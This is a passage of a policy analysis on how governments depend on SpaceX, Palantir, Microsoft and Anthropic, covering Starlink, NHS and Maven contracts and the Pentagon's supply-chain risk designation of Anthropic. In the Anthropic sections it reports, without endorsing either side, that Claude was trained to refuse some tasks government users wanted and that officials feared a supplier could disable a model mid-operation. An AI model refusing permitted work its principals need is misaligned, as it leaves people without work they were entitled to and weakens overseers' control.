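### What SpaceX needs from governments

SpaceX also depends on governments, above all the US government. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer and has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion. SpaceX has built a network of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's intelligence satellites.

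Permits may matter more than contracts, because a company can replace a lost customer but can't lawfully operate without a required licence. SpaceX needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, and permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its satellites and the radio frequencies they use. In January 2026 the FCC approved 7,500 more second-generation satellites, which brought the authorised total to 15,000, about half of what SpaceX had asked for.

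Starlink normally needs a country's permission to sell there. Novelly and Demarest report that it has 12 million customers in more than 160 countries and territories. In 2024 a Brazilian judge froze Starlink's bank accounts to collect fines owed by X, Musk's social network, and ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink told the regulator that it would not block X while its accounts were frozen, but gave in within days. This is one of the few cases in which a technology firm openly defied a binding order from a state that could punish it. In Iran, people use smuggled Starlink terminals despite a government ban. Iran can arrest users, but SpaceX has no business there to lose, and American policy supports the service.

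SpaceX and the US government's dependence on each other became public on 5 June 2025, during a quarrel between Musk and Trump. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk responded that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately, but he withdrew the threat within hours. At the time, Dragon was the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative, Starliner, had developed faults on its first crewed flight the year before and returned to Earth without its crew.

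The government looked for ways to rely less on SpaceX. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and that officials had concluded they could not cancel most of them without harming the Pentagon and NASA. According to The Washington Post, officials had also encouraged SpaceX's competitors to speed up their work.

Mutual dependence describes the episode better than capture. Capture theories predict that a government will drop a threat against a supplier it needs, and the government did so here, but Musk dropped his threat too, and faster. He had said that week that SpaceX expected about $15.5 billion in revenue in 2025, including roughly $1.1 billion, or 7%, from NASA. Losing that money would not have ruined the company, though a hostile government could also have delayed its licences. A sudden break would have done serious harm to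 both sides. Over several years, however, the government can pay for rival rockets, while SpaceX will always need American permission to launch from American soil.

### One owner for satellites and AI models

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. xAI develops the Grok models and had already absorbed X. Musk's main stated reason for the merger was to build data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. SpaceX had just asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites for that purpose. For now the AI business depends on data centres on the ground.

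The merger has a more immediate effect on SpaceX's bargaining with the government. The Pentagon could drop Claude without losing any rockets or satellites, but SpaceX now sells the Pentagon launches, communications and AI for classified networks. If the Pentagon designated SpaceX a supply-chain risk over a dispute about Grok, it would endanger its own access to orbit. It could limit the order to Grok, but SpaceX might retaliate by withdrawing another service, as Musk threatened to do with Dragon.

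The connection also works against the firm. Before the merger, a regulator angry with xAI had no obvious reason to delay a rocket launch. Now one company holds all the licences and contracts, and a dispute over any of them puts the rest at risk. Brazil had already treated Starlink and X as one economic group when they were legally separate. Foreign armies also have reason to worry, because an army that adopted Grok as well as Starlink would depend on one company for both its communications and its analysis, and on one government's export rules for both.

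### Substitutes

No other network available to Ukraine can replace Starlink soon. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, while Eutelsat, the French company that runs the OneWeb network, has over 600.

| Network | Who is behind it | Satellites | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | Eutelsat, with the French state as largest shareholder | Over 600 in orbit | Already built | In service |
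| IRIS² | The EU and European satellite operators | 348 planned | €10.6 billion at signing in 2024 | Early 2030s |
| Lightspeed | Telesat, a Canadian company | 198 planned | CA$2.3 billion contract from Canada | About 2028 |
| Ukrainian network | ICEYE and Nokia, both Finnish, with Ukraine's defence ministry | Not announced | Not announced | First satellites in 2028 |
| Guowang | A Chinese state company | About 13,000 planned | No public total | 2030s |
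| Qianfan | A company backed by Shanghai's government | Up to 15,000 planned | No public total; raised 6.7 billion yuan in 2024 | 2030s |

The number of satellites matters because satellites in low orbit can't stay over one country. Ukraine covers about 0.12% of the Earth's surface. If Starlink's satellites were spread evenly, about 13 would be directly above Ukraine at any moment, compared with fewer than one of OneWeb's. A satellite can serve places that aren't directly beneath it, and OneWeb's orbit is higher, so its coverage is better than these numbers suggest, but its capacity is much lower than Starlink's. An army doesn't need a network that can serve 12 million customers, though, so IRIS² could be useful to European governments with a small fraction of Starlink's satellites.

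Ukraine would also have to replace thousands of Starlink terminals because they can't connect to OneWeb, the satellite consultant Christian von der Ropp told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026). OneWeb's terminals are heavier and more expensive and use more power, which is a serious problem on a drone, though Eutelsat's chief executive insists that drones can use the service.

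When the EU signed the IRIS² contract in December 2024, it planned about 290 satellites. The plan has since grown to 348, according to Euronews' *Europe's answer to Starlink* (2026). Germany is developing its own military network, which suggests that it doesn't want to wait for the EU's or rely on it entirely. Canada's contract with Telesat could eventually give Ukraine a backup to Starlink too, according to Krištopaitytė's *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (2026).

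The Chinese networks are the only planned non-American ones comparable in size to Starlink, but each had little more than a hundred satellites in orbit at the end of 2025. They could become real competitors in Brazil or Malaysia, where Qianfan's operator has signed agreements. Ukraine could hardly rely on them for its drones, given Beijing's close ties to Moscow. Amazon is building a network of more than 3,000 satellites, whose customers would not be subject to Musk's decisions but would still be subject to Washington's.

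If Ukraine switched to Eutelsat, it would still depend on an outside party to keep its service running. Eutelsat's chief executive told French television that the decision to cut off a country would rest with the company's board, not with him alone. That makes an impulsive cut-off less likely, but France is Eutelsat's largest shareholder, and a future French government could also seek concessions from Kyiv.

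## Data platforms and clouds inside the military and civil service

Ukraine can't replace Starlink because no competitor has enough satellites. Palantir has plenty of competitors, but governments that want to stop using its software have struggled to do so. Civil servants and soldiers have spent years building on the software, and much of what they built would not run on anything else.

Palantir's two main products are Foundry, for companies and civilian agencies, and Gotham, for armies, police forces and intelligence services. Both are data platforms, which bring information from many databases into one place where staff can search and act on it.

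### How a platform becomes hard to remove

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients could go home today. The answer is spread across a patient record system, a bed register, a pharmacy database and perhaps a ward manager's spreadsheet. Installing a data platform takes roughly four steps:

1. Engineers connect the platform to each database, so that it can read or copy the data. The old systems keep running.
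2. They map the data to a common model. One database may identify patients by number and another by name and date of birth, so somebody has to decide which records describe the same person, what counts as an admission, and how patients relate to beds and operations. Palantir calls the result an ontology.
3. Staff build workflows on the model. A nurse marks a patient as ready to leave, the pharmacy gets an alert and a manager reassigns the bed, all on the platform.
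4. The hospital trains its staff, rewrites its procedures and gets security approval for the new system.

After the first step, the hospital could drop the platform and lose little. By the end, the ward manager has stopped updating the spreadsheet, new nurses have never seen it, and the model contains hundreds of small decisions that may not be written down anywhere else.

### Who owns the data, the model and the software

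A public body can own all its data and still depend on the supplier of its data platform. In November 2023 the NHS in England chose a consortium led by Palantir to run its Federated Data Platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million. According to a government answer in the UK Parliament, 168 NHS trusts had signed up.

According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir has no rights in the data. It may process the data only as NHS users direct, and it can't sell the data or train AI models on it. The NHS also owns the Canonical Data Model, which it commissioned, and the applications its own staff have built. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the software on which all of this runs. The NHS would therefore have trouble using its data model and applications without that software.

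The privacy campaign group medConfidential disputes the NHS's ownership of its Canonical Data Model. The group's *Critical Intellectual Property of the NHS Canonical Data Model* points out that the published specification gives a server address on Palantir's domain and mentions Palantir more than 1,000 times. That doesn't prove that Palantir owns the model, since naming a supplier in a technical file doesn't transfer any rights. But it suggests that the NHS published a description of how to reach its data through Palantir's software, and that another supplier would have to rework that description.

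### What switching costs

In December 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence announced a three-year, £240.6 million agreement with Palantir without holding a competition. According to its *Transparency Notice* (2025), a new supplier would have to rebuild the data architecture, get fresh security approval and retrain staff, which would disrupt current military operations. The ministry also feared losing compatibility with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies, so each ally that buys the software makes it harder for the others to switch suppliers.

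Officials had a reason to stress these difficulties, because British procurement law allows them to skip a competition on such grounds. Even so, the costs are real, and a simple calculation shows what they are worth to the supplier. If switching costs S once, and the contract with the new supplier would last T years, then switching saves money only if

annual saving × T > S.

The existing supplier can therefore charge up to S / T a year more than an equally good competitor before the customer gains by leaving, where S is the cost of switching and T is the length of the new contract in years. For example, if switching cost £40 million and the new contract ran for five years, the supplier could charge up to £8 million a year more. This is why an agency should count the cost of leaving each time it adds a workflow.

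Four British public bodies have recently had to decide whether to leave Palantir.

| Public body | What Palantir's software does there | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Housing ministry | Managed data on Ukrainian refugees and their hosts | Built its own system and left in September 2025 |
| NHS England | Connects hospital and other health data | Stay until March 2029; start a new tender in late 2027 |
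| National Energy System Operator | Runs two grid-management processes | Renewed to July 2027 without competition, while seeking a replacement |
| Ministry of Defence | Supports military planning and operations | Renewed to March 2029 without competition |

Palantir built the housing ministry's data system for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that placed refugees with British hosts, and initially charged nothing. It then won two contracts worth £10 million without competition, according to a National Audit Office report that Tech Monitor summarised. The government's chief commercial officer objected to the practice in a letter to the company. UKAuthority reported that the auditors also found the ministry had planned to change supplier in 2023 because it might get better value, but decided to stay with Palantir.

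In the summer of 2024, after what had looked like the early stages of infrastructural capture, the ministry started building a replacement with its own staff. MHCLG's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026) recounts that they had less than a year to build it and move three years of data. The ministry says the new system saves it millions of pounds a year and that users find it simpler. This is the ministry's account of its own project, and a single refugee scheme is much easier to move than a health service, but the case shows that a government department can leave a supplier.

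The NHS had committed itself to Palantir for only three years, until March 2027, and could export its data at any time. In June 2026 the government began reviewing the contract after MPs called the reliance on Palantir a weakness (Constantin, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*, 2026). Although the exit terms had looked good, the review concluded that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). In November a health minister, James Frith, told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that a new tender would start in late 2027 (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). He said the transition would end the NHS's "over-dependence" on one supplier (Good Law Project, *WIN*, 2026).

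The break clause was of little use because nobody had prepared a replacement in time. If the government had started a tender in 2025, it might have been able to leave in 2027. Staying also has drawbacks. The Next Web's *Palantir gets £21m from Britain’s grid operator, no competition* reports that a health minister told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of data sharing, and that about 60,000 more people opted out over four months.

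The grid operator has begun looking for a replacement before its contract ends, which the NHS failed to do. But the operator's £21.2 million interim contract allows extensions until July 2028, and The Next Web notes that the problems that would justify an extension, such as old data structures, are much the same as the operator's reasons for not leaving now.

### The US Army's $10 billion agreement

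On 31 July 2025 the US Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. The Army and other Defense Department agencies may buy Palantir's products at agreed discounts up to that limit, but they don't have to spend the full amount (U.S. Army, 2025). The agreement merged 75 contracts, 15 directly with the main supplier and 60 related ones. An Army official said the service could now buy software "a la carte", according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025).

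Merging contracts can strengthen a buyer, since one large customer gets better prices than 75 small ones. It also makes buying from the same supplier again easier than buying from anyone else. The Army says that orders beyond those it consolidated are subject to competition, according to *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026), but officials can approve an order from a single supplier if they justify it. In January 2026 they approved one for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $3.2 million, on the grounds that only Palantir could provide it, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. One small order is weak evidence about the whole agreement, but this one was for the Pentagon's most important Palantir product.

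### Project Maven after Google

When Google gave up its work on Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Palantir joined soon afterwards and became the main industrial partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Maven Smart System's map now shows objects that AI finds in drone footage, along with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. An officer can use the system to select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. In 2024 the US command responsible for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources.

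Palantir's contracts for Maven grew as the military expanded access to the system. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract with a ceiling of $480 million, without considering other suppliers, according to HigherGov. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract was meant to serve thousands of users at five combatant commands. A separate $99.8 million contract that September extended access to all the armed services, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, because it expected many more users, officials told DefenseScoop (2025).

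Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official linked the latest growth to the war with Iran, in which Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its units.

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

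*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes Maven as owned by the government but developed by Palantir. The two descriptions apply to different layers of the system. The Pentagon controls the data and produces some of the AI models, but it pays for licences, and Palantir's documentation describes the system as running on the Palantir platform. If the government owned the platform's software outright, it could ask another company to maintain it.

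Much of the dependence comes from how well Maven works. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, an Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Without Maven, an army would therefore need both the old software and the people who once did the work by hand.

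Palantir also needs the Pentagon, much more than Amazon or Microsoft does. The US government provided about two-fifths of Palantir's revenue in 2024. This looks more like mutual dependence than capture, although a break during a war could harm the Pentagon's operations far more than its finances. Palantir is also harder to replace than Anthropic, whose Claude has run Maven's language features but can be replaced without removing the platform.

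### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A cloud company can become indispensable to a government, but it can also withdraw a service. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, then hired a law firm to investigate again.

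On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records of Israeli storage use in the Netherlands (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had reviewed only its own business records because its privacy commitments kept it from opening a customer's files. Smith thanked The Guardian for information from sources that Microsoft didn't have. Similarly, Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. When a supplier can't monitor how a customer uses its product, enforcing usage restrictions may depend on leaks.

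The decision ended the unit's use of particular services, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The same reporting cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, but The Decoder points out that nobody examined what the stored files contained.

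Israel could cope with the refusal because it had another supplier. Recordings are also easier to move than a platform full of workflows, since audio files work much the same on any company's servers. Governments can protect themselves by contract too. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Project Nimbus, Israel's main cloud agreement with Google and Amazon, prohibits the companies from cutting off Israel's access over how it uses their services.

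### Germany and Switzerland

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law on automated police data analysis and restricted a similar law in Hesse, where the police used a version of Palantir's Gotham. The judges reasoned that combining databases intrudes on privacy beyond the original collection of the data, because it can reveal things about a person that no single database contains. They still allowed such analysis, including with Palantir's software, but required legislators to set stricter conditions, such as a sufficiently concrete danger to an important interest before the police may use the most intrusive methods. Hesse rewrote its law and continued using the software.

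The Swiss army was concerned about becoming dependent on Palantir. In a report dated December 2024, which the Swiss magazine Republik made public a year later, army staff warned that American authorities might gain access to sensitive data and that the army might need Palantir's specialists during a crisis. They recommended considering alternatives. Palantir disputes that its software exposes customers' data in this way. The army could act on a possibility because it had no Palantir workflows to rebuild, whereas Britain's defence ministry would have had to weigh the same possibility against disruption to its operations.

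### The "authoritarian stack"

In *The Authoritarian Stack*, the Italian economist Francesca Bria argues that these contracts are parts of one political project. She says a group of technology billionaires is building a privately controlled system, from cloud platforms to drones and satellites, that states can no longer function without. She describes the Army's agreement as a transfer of "core sovereign security functions" to Palantir, covering battlefield intelligence, logistics, homeland security and immigration control.

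The Army's terms don't support that description. They give Defense Department agencies an option to buy software, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is in a different department, has its own $30 million contract with Palantir. Bria also writes that the NHS bought its platform without meaningful public debate. The NHS did hold an open competition, though Palantir entered it after winning about £60 million in earlier NHS work, some of it without competition.

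Defenders of such contracts reply that governments keep their data, decide what the software is for and can switch suppliers when the contract ends. The NHS's terms support the claim about data. Governments also mostly decide what the software is for. In Maven, officers choose the targets, and the Pentagon's AI chief says that troops rework the system's processes to suit themselves. But Maven can also rank the weapons available for a strike, so whoever designs the ranking influences the choice of weapon. Auditors reported in 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for guiding and measuring the wider programme that includes Maven, which makes it harder to judge whether Palantir or a rival would serve it better.

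The claim that governments can choose another supplier is the weakest of the three. The housing ministry left, but the NHS needs at least two more years, and the defence ministry argued in a legal notice that changing supplier would be disproportionately difficult. Bria's claim about dependence is therefore stronger than her claim about the transfer of authority, and some of the best evidence of dependence comes from the customers.

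Government control of the software also doesn't resolve the concern about authoritarianism. Bria describes ImmigrationOS, which Palantir is building for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, as a way to track migrants in near real time and speed up deportations. Migrants would be no safer if the agency set every task and could replace Palantir at any time. Jacobin's *The Big Tech Deep State* argues the opposite of Bria, that the security state is taking back control of technology it originally created. A new tender can't protect people from that state control, whereas the German court's limits apply to the police whichever company supplies the software.

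## Terms of use: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic used a contract to try to limit what the US armed forces could do with Claude. A contract is a weaker tool than the limits German judges and legislators place on police use of a data platform, because the customer can demand new terms or leave. The Pentagon demanded new terms, and when Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

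### From agreement to ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help spread AI through the department. Military users had more freedom than Anthropic's ordinary customers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. As an example of autonomous warfare, the D.C. Circuit describes Claude classifying an object as a target, deciding that it meets the conditions for attack and launching the strike.

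Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, which may change as the technology improves. It opposed mass surveillance mainly because AI can reveal things about Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address", a problem that better models would make worse.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing wider use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon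 move to another supplier.

The raid that captured Maduro that month increased the mistrust. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael later wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

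On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and none would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

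### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The act also lets the government direct scarce materials and services to defence and pay companies to expand production. In 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

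It is unclear how the Defense Production Act would apply to Claude. The Pentagon could have ordered the existing model without the contractual limits on its use, or ordered Anthropic to train a new model that refused less. Federal rules normally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have used the first exception against an order for the existing model and the second against an order for a new one, though the Commerce Department can override both. The Pentagon never invoked the act, so no court had to decide how it applied.

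The threat still mattered in the litigation because Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated it as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. A government uses this law to obtain something it considers essential, whereas it uses a supply-chain risk designation to get rid of something it considers dangerous. Compelling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude would have done nothing to reduce a risk of sabotage by the company, even if, as a defender of Hegseth could argue, a product can be both essential and risky.

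### The orders of 27 February

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon contractor, from renting servers to Anthropic.

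Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal housing finance regulator, complied within days. The formal determination, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. A memo later that week gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

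Michael had set out the reasons for the determination in four pages. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, had sought a role in approving operations, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on 4 March, the day after the determination, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

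Hegseth used two statutes, and the differences between them largely explain why the case went to two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | To sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" | To sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
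| Main safeguards | Consultation, a written finding that milder measures won't do, and notice to Congress | A similar written finding, and notice to the supplier, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

On 9 March Anthropic sued in California over the older law and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the 2018 law. It had to win both cases to remove the designation completely, because the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems by winning either one. A week earlier, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) had called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would fail in court. So far that prediction has held in one court but not the other.

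### The California rulings

On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from choosing other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

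Some of her evidence on motive is weaker than the rest. The government told her that it would have worried about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, and she concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing. But Hegseth had offered on 24 February to let Anthropic do just that, so this is weak evidence of why he acted three days later. The timing is also ambiguous, because the orders came both a day after Amodei's public statement and on the day the ultimatum expired.

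The breadth of the orders is better evidence. A disagreement over military terms can explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not easily why the government tried to stop defence contractors from using it in unrelated civilian work, or why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it. The orders also attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology.

Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, that the older law did not cover Anthropic's conduct, and that nothing authorised Hegseth's wider boycott. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had access to Claude after deployment. It conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose internal workings people can't readily inspect. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

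### The appeals court's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to a summary of D.C. Circuit filings. It did agree to hear the case quickly.

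On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reasoning ran as follows:

1. The 2018 law covers any person who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Bad motives aren't necessary.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude has refused tasks that government users wanted done. Anthropic therefore does what the law describes, however good its intentions.
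3. It doesn't matter that Anthropic can't change a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon will need newer versions, and Anthropic will shape each of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges' remark that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".
4. The Pentagon could make a clean break without first studying every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

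The third step is the most persuasive, because training is hard to inspect from outside and a buyer that upgrades twice a year has to trust the supplier each time. But this is true of every AI developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the oral argument in May. That could be a reason to test all AI models more thoroughly, but it doesn't distinguish Claude from the models that replaced it.

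Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent focused on the word "manipulate", which she read as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority instead used a dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control".

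The majority has a reasonable textual point. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert". It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. However, under the majority's definition, nearly every software company manipulates its product, and any company that enforces a licence denies some function to somebody. The law itself would then exclude very few suppliers and leave most of the decision to the secretary. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the law show it had other threats in mind.

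Both laws allow a designation only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon could have cancelled its contract with Anthropic, and Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. But cancelling the contract would not have removed Claude from software that other contractors supply, such as Palantir's. The Pentagon could have asked those contractors to use a different model, though that would have taken longer than a blanket order.

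The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older, narrower law, but the two rulings are hard to reconcile on motive. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Lin found that the company's public criticism was a substantial motive. She was also judging a larger set of actions, including the government-wide ban and the boycott, which the 2018 law did not authorise.

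As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts and subcontracted work on them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin had blocked Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

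### The argument against a corporate veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. The argument behind this accusation has four premises:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country uses lawful force.
2. In a crisis, a refusal or a delay can cost lives.
3. A supplier that restricts lawful uses can cause a refusal or a delay.
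4. The Pentagon can't know in advance which lawful uses it will need.

On this view, the Pentagon should buy AI only from companies that allow every lawful use. The appeals court accepted much of this, stating that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer makes a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

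The third premise is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual limits. It could have sued or declined to renew the contract, but neither would have stopped an operation on the day it took place. A model trained to refuse could stop one, but the Pentagon would have that problem even if the contract allowed every use. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. If that is what they meant, they were asking for something closer to a veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions.

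Surveillance using data that anybody can buy is a hard case for the government. Companies sell phone location records. Suppose an intelligence agency buys these records for everyone in a city, and its lawyers conclude that it doesn't need a warrant because it bought them. An AI model could then work out who across the city attended a protest, who visits which doctor and who has been meeting a journalist. Human analysts could do this for only a few people.

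An "all lawful uses" clause permits this surveillance if the lawyers are right that it is legal. If they are wrong, the people under surveillance will probably never find out and so can't sue. The principle that elected leaders should decide doesn't settle the matter in the Pentagon's favour, because Congress is also elected and has never voted on this kind of AI surveillance, nor does it make Anthropic the right body to decide. But Anthropic's refusal keeps only its own model out of the programme, and Congress could still authorise or prohibit the programme as a whole.

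### The argument for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic argues that, under the ordinary rules of commerce, a seller can decide what to offer and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. It disclosed its limits, and the Pentagon had worked with them for two years. Anthropic also argues that it knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, so it has a legitimate reason to rule out uses in which mistakes would kill people, and that it had a constitutional right to explain its position in public. It concludes that the government may respond to its refusal by ending the contract, but not by targeting the rest of its business.

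This argument assumes that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. Hegseth said it could, which helps Anthropic, because a supplier that the Pentagon can replace has no veto in practice. If the Pentagon could not have replaced Claude, it would have had a stronger case for using the Defense Production Act but a weaker one for banning Claude.

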